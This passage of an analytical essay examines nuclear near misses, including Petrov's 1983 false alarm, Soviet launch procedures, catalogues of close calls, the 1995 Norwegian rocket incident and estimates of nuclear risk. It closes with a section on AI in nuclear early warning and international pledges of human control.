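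That estimate was probably too pessimistic. Suppose an officer puts the chance of an American attack on a given night at 1 in 10,000, and the chance that a new and unreliable system falsely reports one at 1 in 100. When the siren sounds, the odds are about 100 to 1 that the warning is false. If nearly all false warnings show only a handful of missiles, but only one in ten real attacks would look that small, then seeing five missiles raises the odds to about 1,000 to 1. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the small count was a good reason for doubt. Oko's reputation for unreliability also made the night safer, because it gave the officer another reason to doubt the warning.

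Petrov's superiors praised him at first. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, reports that they promised him a reward that never came, then reprimanded him for not filling in the log as events unfolded and moved him to another post. He retired early and later had a nervous breakdown. Petrov believed that the investigators wanted a scapegoat, and that to reward him they would have had to blame someone else, probably the influential scientists who had designed the system. If so, the inquiry fits Sagan's account of blame quite well, since criticizing Petrov's logbook was much less damaging to the armed forces than admitting they had put a satellite network into service too early.

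### How much rests on his word

Part of the story has sources other than Petrov. General Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile defence forces, made the incident public in the early 1990s, and Podvig cites his memoir for the commission and its findings. But the account of events in the control room comes almost entirely from Petrov. No log or recording confirms how long he took, which checks the warning passed, or what he said on the telephone. Podvig's account of those minutes relies on Hoffman's interviews with Petrov, so it does not independently corroborate Hoffman's.

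*The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical article from the PIR Center, a Moscow research institute, compares Petrov's interviews and finds that some details changed. In some versions his orders forbade him to use what the operators at the monitors told him, while in others their failure to see a launch helped him decide. He also described a red button at his post, under a sealed metal cap and connected to nothing, but Vasily Lata, a retired lieutenant-general, told the institute that there had never been such a button. The article also says, without giving a source, that the army discharged Petrov for disclosing the incident, but Petrov told the BBC that he had kept silent for ten years.

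The timing of Petrov's decision also casts doubt on one of the reasons given for it. Petrov told the Russian news agency TASS that he had called his superiors after two minutes, and Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* puts his decision at less than five minutes after the alert began. Russia Matters and Physics Today say that one of his reasons was that ground radars had detected nothing, but the radars could not have seen missiles from Montana that early. He may have added this reason later, after the radars had confirmed his judgement. The BBC's mention of "satellite radar operators" who had registered no missiles may be a garbled reference to the people watching the satellite's pictures.

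None of this means Petrov was dishonest. He was describing a few frightening minutes ten, twenty or thirty years later, often through translators. But the details that matter most to accident theorists, such as what his instructions allowed and which check persuaded him, are among the least certain.

### Would a launch have followed?

In the usual version, Petrov was the last barrier to war. Meyer (2022), in *Cuban Missile Crisis a misplaced tape*, writes that Petrov disobeyed standing orders, and quotes an American congressman who said that the Soviet Union would otherwise probably have ordered a massive strike. The BBC states that Petrov decided not to report the launches to his superiors, but by his own account in the same article, he telephoned headquarters about the alarm within minutes.

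Petrov could not have hidden the alarm, because the computers appear to have sent it up the chain of command automatically, as far as the General Staff. Forden and colleagues infer from Petrov's account that the staff may have been calling him to ask for more information. His superiors therefore already had the computers' warning, and his report gave them a reason to reject it.

Podvig has reconstructed what would have had to happen before a launch:

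| Stage | Responsible | September 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite alarm | Serpukhov-15 | Five launches reported |
| Assessment | Command post of the early-warning army | Received the alarm, then Petrov's report |
| Assessment | Command centre of the Air Defence Forces | Probably received both |
| Assessment and call to the leaders | General Staff | Probably received both; no sign of a call |
| Preliminary command | Political and military leaders together | No sign of one |
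| Confirmation, normally by nuclear explosions on Soviet soil | General Staff | None |
| Launch order | Political and military leaders | None |

In peacetime, Soviet missile units physically could not carry out a launch order. The preliminary command connected the channels for sending such an order. Because it did not order a launch, leaders might have given it on fairly weak evidence. The General Staff would then wait for explosions.

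A government that waits for explosions must be confident that enough of its forces will survive them. Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and early 1970s but decided against making it their main plan. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most of the Soviet missiles in their silos. The Soviet Union also had no radar stations far beyond its borders, so its leaders would have had very little time. Nor did it need many of its weapons to survive. One Soviet document assumed that an attack would leave about 15 per cent of the mobile launchers, enough to destroy 80 targets in the United States. In the early 1980s the armed forces began preparing to fire while an attack was still under way, but this plan still required them to wait for the first explosions.

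Podvig concludes that other officers would probably have recognised the alarm as false without Petrov, and that the danger is "somewhat exaggerated". His argument is strong, but parts of it are open to doubt. He accepts that the Soviet Union was technically able to launch on warning, and his own view has changed. In *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System*, Podvig (1994) called the ability to launch on warning an important part of both countries' deterrence, but in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*, Podvig (2003) argued that the Soviet system was never meant for launch on warning. In *Stabilizing Decisions*, Dvorkin (2015), a retired Russian general, lists launch on warning among the kinds of strike that the Cold War produced in both countries. Bruce Blair thought that leaders told of an incoming attack, with only a couple of minutes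 to decide, would have chosen to retaliate.

Podvig's later account has better evidence than his earlier one, including a book by Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet missile officer, and an interview with Gennady Khromov about the history of the Soviet strategic forces. But these sources describe how the system was supposed to work, and frightened leaders can depart from a plan. Some Soviet leaders were frightened in 1983. Yuri Andropov, who led the country by then, had told his officers in 1981, when he was head of the KGB, that their main task was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. The National Security Archive (2018) published his speech with other documents which confirm that senior Soviet figures feared, to varying degrees, a Western first strike in 1983. On the invented figures above, an officer who thought an attack was a hundred times more likely would still have had odds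 of 10 to 1 that the warning was false, because it showed only five missiles. A leader who expected a small opening strike on Moscow's command posts might not have taken the low number as a sign of a false alarm.

Even a preliminary command would have increased the danger, because it allowed a reserve command post to order a launch if its staff detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. An accidental launch would then have required two more failures: a false report of explosions and a break in communications. Failures of both kinds had occurred in the American bomb alarm and warning lines in the 1960s. Someone at the post would still have had to decide to order the launch, and it seems unlikely that all of this would have happened in one night. Petrov's report most likely prevented an alarming telephone call to the Soviet leadership, and perhaps a preliminary command.

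### Other Soviet alarms

The higher command posts' handling of other false alarms is better evidence than guesses about 1983. On 13 January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Soviet Far East, while showing the system to a visiting party official, ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff. Officers at the early-warning army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. In March 1979 the system processed the path of an American missile, used for calibration, as though it were real. Neither alarm started the procedure for retaliation.

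In both cases, officers further up dealt with an alarm that the people below had failed to stop, so Petrov's post was not the only place where someone could catch an error. But a margin of seven minutes is thin, and the two cases also suggest poor learning from errors. Test data caused a false warning in 1978, and something very similar caused another fourteen months later, a repetition much like NORAD's.

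Petrov said "they were lucky it was me". He told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that the others, as professional soldiers, would have passed the alarm on. But in an earlier incident, in the mid-1970s, most officers did question an alert. A technical fault sent about thirty command centres of the missile forces an order to go on combat alert, and all but one recognised it as a mistake and did not obey. These were different officers in a different service, and Podvig does not report how they recognised the mistake, but Soviet officers were evidently capable of doubting a machine. The same scepticism might have led them to disregard a genuine order in a real crisis.

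### Perrow's reading and Berkeley's

A follower of Perrow would trace the alarm to a precaution. The designers chose the grazing angle partly to keep out reflected sunlight, but on certain days it let in far more. The orbit, season, clouds and software each behaved normally, but together they produced a false report of an attack. The crew searched for a fault but found none. The 28 or 29 checks likely suffered a common-cause failure, because if they all used the same signal from the same satellite, a convincing glare could pass every one. The outcome then depended partly on which officer was on duty.

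The argument is weakest on whether anyone could have foreseen the glare. The Congressional Budget Office wrote that the United States had solved this problem decades earlier with processors that could tell a missile from bright sunlight on high cloud, and that Russia seemed to lack the technology. American engineers had already dealt with the hazard, so it was hardly unimaginable. The alarm looks more like one of Downer's epistemic accidents that stopped early. The Soviet designers held a reasonable belief about sunlight and the atmosphere that was wrong in certain conditions, and those conditions would have returned with the next equinox. The designers learned from the alarm, rewriting the software and adding the geostationary satellite.

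High-reliability theorists can explain much of Petrov's role. The armed forces had put someone who understood the software in charge of the shift, and he kept his knowledge current by working regular shifts. When the computer and the pictures disagreed, he decided which to trust. The Berkeley group had observed similar practices on aircraft carriers. The system also had three more levels of command above him and radars that worked on a different principle from the satellites.

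The visual check was a weaker safeguard than the radars because its pictures came from the satellite that had raised the alarm, but it was still useful because people may recognize glare where an algorithm detects a launch. Podvig also attributes the calm response to operators' distrust of the warning systems, which they widely regarded as unreliable. They tended to interpret odd signals as malfunctions. That habit was protective in 1983 but would have been a handicap in a real attack, so it is an odd basis for a theory of reliability. If Oko had worked perfectly for ten years before glare first caused a false alarm, the officer on duty would have had less reason to doubt it.

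Which reading is right depends heavily on Petrov's written instructions, and published accounts of them conflict. Forden and colleagues write that his centre was supposed to validate warnings before forwarding them. PIR Center maintains that he had to report the alarm and leave the analysis to the main warning centre, while the BBC says the rules told him to go by the computer. If he was instructed to use his judgement, the organisation had planned for a case like this and deserves some of the credit. If he was forbidden to use it, he avoided the error by breaking the rules, and another officer might have confirmed the attack.

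Lata claimed that the satellites were still on trial and "not introduced into the control loop." If so, the night was much less dangerous, but the claim is hard to reconcile with the system's formal acceptance in 1982 and with an alarm that travelled automatically to the General Staff. The staff's log for that night could settle the matter. If officers had rejected the alarm before Petrov's report arrived, the other layers worked without him. If they were about to call the leadership when his report came in, he was as important as his admirers believe. The duty records at Serpukhov-15 might also help by showing how his colleagues had handled earlier false alarms.

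### A Soviet case in an American debate

The 1983 false alarm came from a satellite, whereas satellites had helped to expose NORAD's errors in 1979 and 1980. The Cato Institute sensibly concludes from the known false alerts that both sides need reliable warning satellites. But an officer who had learned from the other cases to trust the satellite would be badly prepared for a case like Petrov's.

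The Soviet case also separates warning errors from readiness to launch, which tend to appear together in the American records. Sagan found a warning system that produced errors and forces ready to act on its reports within minutes. The Soviet warning system was, if anything, worse, but more steps separated a false warning from a launch. Missile units could not fire until the leaders had connected them, and the leaders planned to wait for explosions. In Perrow's terms, the planners had loosened the coupling between warning and launch, as he recommends, although their reasons had more to do with geography and missile accuracy than with accidents. Leveson and her colleagues can fairly cite this as an example of coupling that governments choose. Podvig still thinks that nuclear command as a whole looks complex and tightly coupled enough for normal accidents.

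Historians know too little about the Soviet forces to repeat Sagan's test on them. Podvig writes that documents on Soviet accidents hardly exist, and that most of the evidence is memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. He is fairly confident that the most serious incidents have come to light, but he cannot tell whether the armed forces learned from them. In place of fuller evidence, people now cite the story of one brave officer in arguments about how far to trust machines with nuclear warning.

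The officers who now do Petrov's job may have more influence on a decision to launch than he did. Since 2020, Russia's published nuclear doctrine has listed reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against the country or its allies among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. A 2024 revision added a massive launch of aircraft and other means of attack. Podvig doubts that this proves a change in practice, since the geography is the same and a vague threat may be useful in itself. If Russia did move to launch on warning, its leaders would no longer have to wait for an explosion before responding, and a false alarm from a satellite would be more dangerous than the one in 1983.

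## Catalogues of near misses since the Cold War

Since the Cold War, researchers have collected Petrov's alarm and other incidents into catalogues of near misses. A catalogue can cover several countries and many decades, so it might show how often nuclear forces come close to disaster, which no single case can. The main catalogues differ greatly in length, and their compilers reach opposite conclusions about many of the same incidents.

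### Thirteen cases from Chatham House

The best-known list is Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort*, in which Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) described 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 where, by their account, someone contemplated using nuclear weapons and nearly did so through misjudgement or misperception. They drew on declassified documents, testimony and interviews. They concluded that the world had been lucky and that on several occasions an individual had prevented disaster, often by disobeying protocol.

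The cases have little in common. Four began when a radar, satellite or computer wrongly indicated an attack: the NORAD warnings of 1979 and 1980, Petrov's alarm, and a Norwegian research rocket in 1995. Lewis and colleagues attribute five others at least partly to the escalation of a conflict. One is the fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999, where the danger was that a government might decide to use nuclear weapons. Another case is the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, when the plotters took the briefcase that linked President Gorbachev to the nuclear forces and kept it for about three days. Nobody reported an attack during the coup, and the nuclear commanders later maintained that they had never been in danger of losing control. Perrow and the Berkeley group both discussed false warnings, but neither set out to explain why governments escalate a border war.

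Some cases are listed because of what one side may have believed. In November 1983, NATO staffs rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Soviet air forces in Eastern Europe went on higher alert, and Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for Britain, passed on Moscow's fear that the exercise might hide a real attack. But General Andrian Danilevich, then at the Soviet General Staff, said that nobody there had believed an attack was imminent. Lewis and colleagues report both versions and note that the Soviet archives have released nothing on how the Politburo or the General Staff reacted. Another compiler could exclude the exercise on the same evidence.

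They also repeated some official explanations. Their table attributes the NORAD warning of 1979 to an exercise tape and that of June 1980 to a faulty chip, although NORAD's own tests confirmed neither. Anyone who uses the table to work out what usually causes near misses will partly be counting the military's early explanations. The total also depends on judgement. Two years later, Lewis and Aghlani (2016) presented 12 cases for the same institute in *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons*.

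### Accidents with weapons

Lewis and colleagues deliberately left out accidents with the weapons themselves, which the American journalist Eric Schlosser had covered a year earlier in his book *Command and Control*. Schlosser built the book around an explosion in September 1980 at a Titan II missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas. A technician had dropped a tool, which pierced a fuel tank. The explosion threw the warhead out of the silo but did not detonate it.

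Schlosser also did much to publicise the Goldsboro accident of January 1961, when a B-52 broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One came down by parachute and went through most of its arming steps before a single switch, still set to "safe", stopped the sequence. The other fell without a parachute and buried itself in a field. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also damaged the contacts inside, and the bomb had missed an earlier step in the sequence because its parachute had not opened.

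The switch that kept one bomb from detonating after a gentle landing failed on the buried bomb, where the violent crash moved it. Nobody could choose how a bomb would land, so it is hard to give the designers full credit for the switch, even though they had provided several barriers and at least one held on each bomb.

American officials had tried to decide how much of this risk the country should accept. Lewis and colleagues take the officials' figures from Schlosser. In 1955 the Army proposed treating accidental nuclear explosions like earthquakes and other natural disasters, and accepting a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 that a hydrogen bomb would detonate in the United States and 1 in 125 that an atomic bomb would. Two years later the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project wanted the chance that a hydrogen bomb would explode accidentally over a ten-year life to be below 1 in 10 million.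 Because this limit applied to each weapon separately, an arsenal of 10,000 hydrogen bombs that only just met it would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accidental explosion each year, ten times the Army's proposed figure for hydrogen bombs.

Accident records can't confirm odds like these. The Pentagon's official list includes 32 accidents, none of which caused a nuclear detonation. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the chance of detonation per accident could still be as high as 9 per cent. Officials were confident that the real figure was millions of times smaller, but they relied on engineering analysis that Sandia later questioned.

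### Sixty incidents and a sceptic

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) compiled 60 incidents from earlier literature in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, written for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research group. They wanted data for a model with 14 scenarios of how nuclear war might begin, so they included many kinds of incident. Their list includes the bear at Duluth, the Thule and Goldsboro crashes, the war in Ukraine that began in 2014, the terrorist group Al Qaeda and, as the only actual nuclear war, the Second World War.

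The paper does not rate how close any incident came to the use of nuclear weapons, because experts disagree about it. That was sensible, but the paper also states that the Norwegian rocket incident "nearly saw Russia launch nuclear weapons".

Baum and colleagues illustrate the disagreement by contrasting the Chatham House catalogue with a 2017 article by Bruno Tertrais. Tertrais reviews dozens of alleged crises and technical incidents and argues that none since the Second World War came close to nuclear war. He credits the people in charge of the weapons, who in his view have nearly always been careful.

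| Compiler | On the list | Main sources | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues | 13 cases of near use | Declassified documents, testimony, interviews | Often close, and the world was lucky |
| Schlosser | Accidents with American weapons | Accident records, interviews | Weapons were less safe than officials claimed |
| Baum and colleagues | 60 incidents of many kinds | Earlier literature | None offered |
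| Tertrais | Alleged crises and technical incidents | Published accounts | Almost never close |

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from Andøya, off the coast of northern Norway, to study the northern lights. The range had launched more than 600 rockets, but this one, a four-stage Black Brant XII, was much bigger than any before it. Russian radar operators at Olenegorsk, in the Arctic, detected it and could not at first tell it from a Trident missile fired by an American submarine. According to Frontline's *A close call*, a Trident launched from that area could have reached the Russian mainland in ten minutes.

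One missile could not have disarmed Russia, and in 1983 Petrov had judged even five from Montana too few to be a credible attack. But Russian officers had considered that the Americans might explode a single warhead at high altitude to blind the radars before a larger attack. A lone missile from the north in 1995 was therefore more alarming than the five had been.

The Norwegian foreign ministry had given notice of the launch in a letter dated 21 December 1994. Some accounts say that the letter got lost in the post, and others that the Russian foreign ministry failed to pass it on. The right people may also have received it and expected another routine launch. General Mikhail Kolesnikov, chief of the General Staff, complained that Norway had given no precise time. His complaint had some basis, although Lewis and colleagues treat the letter as proof that he was wrong. The Norwegians had allowed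 for a launch on any day from 15 January to 10 February, between five in the morning and noon, a window of 189 hours. They named the type of rocket and its four stages but did not mention that it would be unusually large.

The first public reports were wrong in a different way. The Moscow Times' *False report of missile attack sets off alarm* describes an early claim that Russia had shot down a missile. The claim briefly unsettled the currency markets, and Russian officials immediately said they knew of no such event. The next day President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his "black" suitcase for the first time and had tracked the rocket with the defence minister and his generals.

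Yeltsin's statement is the main evidence that the alarm reached him, and he had reasons to exaggerate. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) compiles Western and Russian accounts of the incident. The war in Chechnya was damaging Russia's reputation as a military power, and the newspaper *Kommersant* suggested that week that Yeltsin had mentioned the briefcase to remind the West what Russia still had. *Izvestia* later reported that the officers who ran missile defence were resisting a takeover by the Strategic Missile Forces, which gave them a reason to show they were useful. Pavel Podvig told Russia Matters that the alarm had probably got as far as the command centre of the early-warning army. He found it "quite plausible" that someone staged the scene with the briefcase for Yeltsin the next day.

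Chatham House's own position has softened. In 2014 Lewis and colleagues wrote that Yeltsin learned of the launch within minutes and deliberated by telephone with Kolesnikov. A later study from Chatham House says it is not at all clear whether he became involved immediately, later that day or only afterwards. The main claims about the incident have very different support:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
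| Norway gave notice | The text of the letter |
| Russian radars detected the rocket and raised an alarm | Russian and Western accounts agree |
| Yeltsin used the briefcase on the day | His own statement, which Podvig doubts |
| The missile forces went on higher alert | *The Washington Post* reported that they did; the former Russian diplomat Nikolai Sokov wrote that the alert reportedly never reached launch crews |
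| Officers told Yeltsin he had to launch | The American analyst Joseph Cirincione wrote in 2013 that "we believe" they did |
| Russia might have launched | Counterfactual |

Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Podvig rated it "3 out of 10". The American organisation NTI gives the most dramatic account, in which Yeltsin's advisers put the button on his desk and tell him that Russia is under attack, but it wrongly dates the launch to June.

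Pry and Podvig disagree about Yeltsin's part, and they also judge the danger by different standards. Pry judges it by how far up the chain of command the alarm went. He stresses that no leader had ever before opened such a briefcase believing that the threat was real. Podvig considers what would still have had to happen before a launch. He says that the Russian system was not designed to launch anything in response to one missile, and that the standard procedure, as in 1983, was to wait for nuclear explosions. That argument holds even if Yeltsin's account was entirely true. Valery Yarynich, whom Chatham House quotes, also rejected the idea that the briefcase was a button. It conveyed the president's permission, and crews at the General Staff's command posts would still have had to act on it.

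Podvig's low rating is therefore better supported than Pry's, although it depends on how the system was meant to work and on conversations with people who knew it. Podvig acknowledges in *Reducing the risk of accidental launch* (2005) that Russia has never officially disclosed what followed the detection. It also helped that Moscow and Washington had agreed in 1994 to stop aiming missiles at each other, and that two working Russian satellites covered the American missile fields and would presumably have detected any larger attack that followed.

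The Russian military said that its system had worked exactly as it should, because it stopped the alarm in time. High-reliability theorists could agree. A follower of Perrow would point to the combination of a mislaid or misunderstood letter, hundreds of routine launches that had shaped people's expectations, and a rocket whose first stage came from a retired American missile. Still, the problem could have been foreseen, since the radar crew at Moorestown had faced much the same one with the Titan launch of October 1962. Washington and Moscow now have centres for exchanging launch notices, but according to Chatham House, Norway and Russia still have no such arrangement.

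### How much was luck?

Benoît Pelopidas, who helped compile the 2014 catalogue, developed its claim about luck in *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), which argues that overconfidence in our ability to control nuclear weapons is itself a danger. A peaceful outcome is evidence of good control only if the controls produced it. If they failed, or nobody was in a position to use them, the same outcome should lower our confidence, but people tend to count it as a success. Pelopidas also challenges the assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into caution. If some leaders aren't frightened, nobody can rely on the next crisis ending as the last one did. His main example is France, where he found the overconfidence particularly acute after studying how French views of the Cuban missile crisis had changed.

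Some critics think that writers on nuclear danger exaggerate it. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, observes that the world has been through many crises since 1945, including wars that involved nuclear states, without anyone using a nuclear weapon again. He suggests that there may have been no real threat of thermonuclear war since 1962. Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis that year at "between one in three and even", but Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, allows that this estimate may have been too pessimistic.

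Stigler's doubt is reasonable. Kennedy was estimating the odds of an outcome that he and Khrushchev would largely decide, and he could not observe those odds any better than historians can. Gavin's appeal to the peaceful record is weaker, because the record could easily have been the same even if the annual risk was fairly high.

Much of the disagreement with Tertrais is about what counts as luck. He counts an officer's good judgement as prudence, while Pelopidas and his co-authors count some of the same judgements as luck. It would help to ask whether another officer in the same post would probably have done the same. Nearly every command centre ignored the mistaken Soviet alert order in the mid-1970s, so the outcome did not depend on one unusual man. Nobody can say with much confidence that another officer would have handled Petrov's alarm as he did.

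Writers who stress luck should count bad luck as well as good. An unlucky alignment of the sun, clouds and a satellite set off the alarm in 1983, and an unlucky choice of rocket confused the Russians in 1995. Catalogues include only incidents in which something went wrong, so nearly all of them begin with bad luck. A compiler who records only the good luck at the end will make the whole system look luckier than it was.

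### What a count can prove

There was no nuclear war in the 80 years from 1946 to 2025. If the risk was the same each year, this rules out an annual risk above about 3.7 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, because at 3.7 per cent the chance of 80 years without a war would be only about 5 per cent, or (1 − 0.037)⁸⁰.

It seems natural to expect near misses to improve this estimate. Suppose there were 12 of them, all equally dangerous, and that a war could begin only through such an incident. None of the 12 led to war, so by the same reasoning the chance of war in each was at most 22 per cent. They occurred at a rate of 12/80, or 0.15 a year, and 0.15 × 22 per cent gives an annual risk of at most 3.3 per cent. Longer lists give almost the same answer:

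| Near misses in 80 years | Highest chance of war in each | Near misses per year | Highest annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 0.15 | 3.3% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 0.75 | 3.7% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 7.5 | 3.7% |

Each additional near miss raises the estimated rate of near misses but lowers the upper bound on the chance that any one of them leads to war, and the two effects almost cancel out. With *n* near misses in 80 years and no war, that upper bound is roughly 3/*n* and the yearly rate of near misses is *n*/80, so the upper bound on the yearly chance of war is about 3/80 whatever *n* is.

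The result does not depend on using a 95 per cent limit. If we start by treating every possible probability of war per incident as equally likely, then after *n* incidents without war, we would estimate the probability of war in the next one as 1/(*n* + 2). That implies an annual risk of about 1.1 per cent with 12 near misses and 1.2 per cent with 60.

The political scientist Andrew Bennett hopes that more complete lists will help establish a lower bound on nuclear risks, since the true number of close calls is presumably higher than the number publicly known. Such lists can give a lower bound on the number of close calls, but estimating the risk of war also requires knowing how close each one came to war.

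The most useful fact about a near miss is therefore how many safeguards remained. Suppose each remaining safeguard would have failed one time in ten, independently of the others. Twelve incidents with one safeguard left would produce an average of 12 × 0.1 = 1.2 wars in 80 years, a risk of about 1.5 per cent a year. With three safeguards left each time, the same 12 incidents would produce 12 × 0.001 = 0.012 wars, or 0.015 per cent a year, a hundredth of the risk. Even 60 incidents with three safeguards left would add less danger than one incident with one safeguard left. These figures are invented, and safeguards may share a cause of failure, as the Thule case illustrates. Three safeguards may then protect little better than one.

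The severity assigned to the Norwegian rocket incident therefore matters more than its inclusion in a catalogue. If Podvig is right about the procedures, several barriers remained and the incident adds little to the total. But it might outweigh most of the other cases combined if Cirincione is right that officers told Yeltsin to launch.

Modellers try to include the remaining steps explicitly. Baum and colleagues describe a 2008 model by the engineer Martin Hellman, who multiplied the rate of events that could start something like the Cuban missile crisis by the chance of each later stage:

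- 0.06 such events a year
- a 33 per cent chance that an event grows into a crisis
- a 10 to 50 per cent chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon
- a 10 to 50 per cent chance that one use leads to full-scale war

Hellman's four numbers multiply to between about 0.02 and 0.5 per cent a year. He based the first two on only three historical events. He had to guess the last two, which account for the whole 25-fold range, because no such crisis has ever gone that far.

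Hellman argues that even a rough estimate of the risk of nuclear war would be useful. He would accept a risk of 1 in 100 million a year, about the same as the risk of an asteroid impact large enough to cause extinction. At 1 per cent a year, a child born today would be more likely than not to experience a nuclear war.

The 3.7 per cent limit also has two weaknesses that Baum and colleagues raise against any estimate from historical frequency. The first is that the risk changes with politics, so an average over 80 years may be a poor guide to next year's risk. The second is a selection effect. If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be left to count it, so survivors would find no such war in the record however dangerous the period had been. The effect is probably only partial, since most imaginable wars would leave some people alive, but it makes the absence of a very large war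 weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The problem affects near misses less because people survive to record them.

### Missing cases

Lewis and colleagues warn that their 13 cases may be only the known part of a much larger number. They found too little about China and North Korea to list any incident there, and France does not appear in their table either. They also worry that the countries that release the most information look the most dangerous. The problem is clearer in some other lists. A reader commenting on the online essay *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down* noted that six of its cases were purely American, while Britain, China, France, India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan had none. The reader added that the 25-year declassification rule is American, and that close calls are hard to recognise even in released files.

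France's absence from the lists does not mean that it had no accidents. Pelopidas (2019), in *France*, found accidents, close calls and mismanagement there, and discusses how hard it is for outsiders to check claims about French command and control. The Soviet Union may be the largest gap in the lists. Podvig writes that its arsenal at its peak had tens of thousands of warheads, thousands of them ready for use at short notice, yet hardly any documents on its accidents are available.

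Catalogues can also omit whole categories of incidents. CISAC's *The Conundrum of Close Calls* introduces new evidence, collected by Reid Pauly and Sagan, of times when political instability threatened nuclear test sites, weapons in transit and deployed weapons. A compiler who looks only for false warnings will miss these incidents.

The lists could be biased in either direction. Officials have the most reason to hide the worst incidents, so the missing cases may be closer calls than the published ones. But writers prefer dramatic stories, and there must be many minor errors that somebody quickly corrected and no historian has published. Given the arithmetic above, fifty more minor errors would hardly change an estimate of the risk, but a single log showing that officers had recommended a launch to their head of government would change it a great deal.

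The catalogues are not fully independent of one another. Baum and colleagues drew on earlier literature that includes the Chatham House list, which in turn cites Sagan, Schlosser and Phillips. When several catalogues include the same incident, they may all be repeating one account, as has happened with the 1979 training tape incident.

Lists of near misses don't decisively support either school, because the theories are about how organisations behave and most catalogues record mainly what happened. Tertrais's careful officers are consistent with the Berkeley group's theory, but to support it he would have to show that training, redundancy or leadership made them careful. Lewis and colleagues' disobedient individuals are consistent with Sagan's account if their organisations had in fact forbidden what they did, which is uncertain in Petrov's case. The false warnings give slightly clearer evidence.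 Of the four from radars, satellites and computers on the Chatham House list, only the 1995 warning may have reached a national leader while it was still unresolved, which supports the Berkeley group's view that organisations can catch errors. But the warnings also support Sagan's doubts about whether organisations learn from errors, since test data caused false warnings in both 1962 and 1979, and in 1995 the people watching the radar were again unprepared for a harmless launch.

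## Artificial intelligence in nuclear warning and command

In 1979, 1980 and 1983, officers checked computer warnings of an attack against other evidence and rejected them. Military planners now want software to do part of that checking. Several governments have promised that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but have said much less about the software that will inform those humans.

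### Plans and inferences

The public evidence about AI in nuclear warning consists mostly of American development plans. Agahi (2026) describes them in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group. In existing systems, computers already detect and track possible launches, and operators interpret the results. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the U.S. Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it was likely to be a missile. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for technology that would combine data from satellites, radars and other intelligence sources and find connections that analysts might miss.

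Neither project shows that officers at NORAD rely on such software today, and neither gives a model any authority over a launch. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, Isabelle Williams makes the broader claim that AI is already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise, and lists intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support among its uses. Her examples come from the conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran, so applying them to nuclear forces is an inference. The inference is reasonable because a president in a nuclear crisis would read reports from many of the same intelligence agencies.

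### Promises of human control

On 16 November 2024 President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that their countries would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". A government could keep this promise even if its officers accepted every assessment of a possible attack produced by an AI model, because the model would not be making the decision to use nuclear weapons. France and Britain have made a broader promise, which covers "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" and so applies to AI models used in warning systems.

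The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes both promises. This non-binding resolution, adopted on 1 December, demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole. It also urged nuclear states to publish policies stating that such systems would not initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own.

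In November, a committee of the UN General Assembly approved the draft resolution by 115 votes to 8, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The final vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, notes that every nuclear-armed state voted against the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained.

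The United States, France and Britain voted against a text that quoted their own promises. Their votes were formally consistent with those promises, because a government can promise to control its own decisions and still refuse to let the Assembly make demands about its whole command system. But the votes suggest that these governments want to define their promises themselves. India, which had abstained, told a UN committee in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to ANI's *Universal, non-discriminatory and verifiable*.

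President Donald Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, has given the fullest account of their agreement. He said on television the day after the meeting that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent also said that humans should be "involved" in any military decisions that AI makes. His account covers far more than nuclear weapons, but involvement is weaker than control, and his wording leaves it unclear who would decide.

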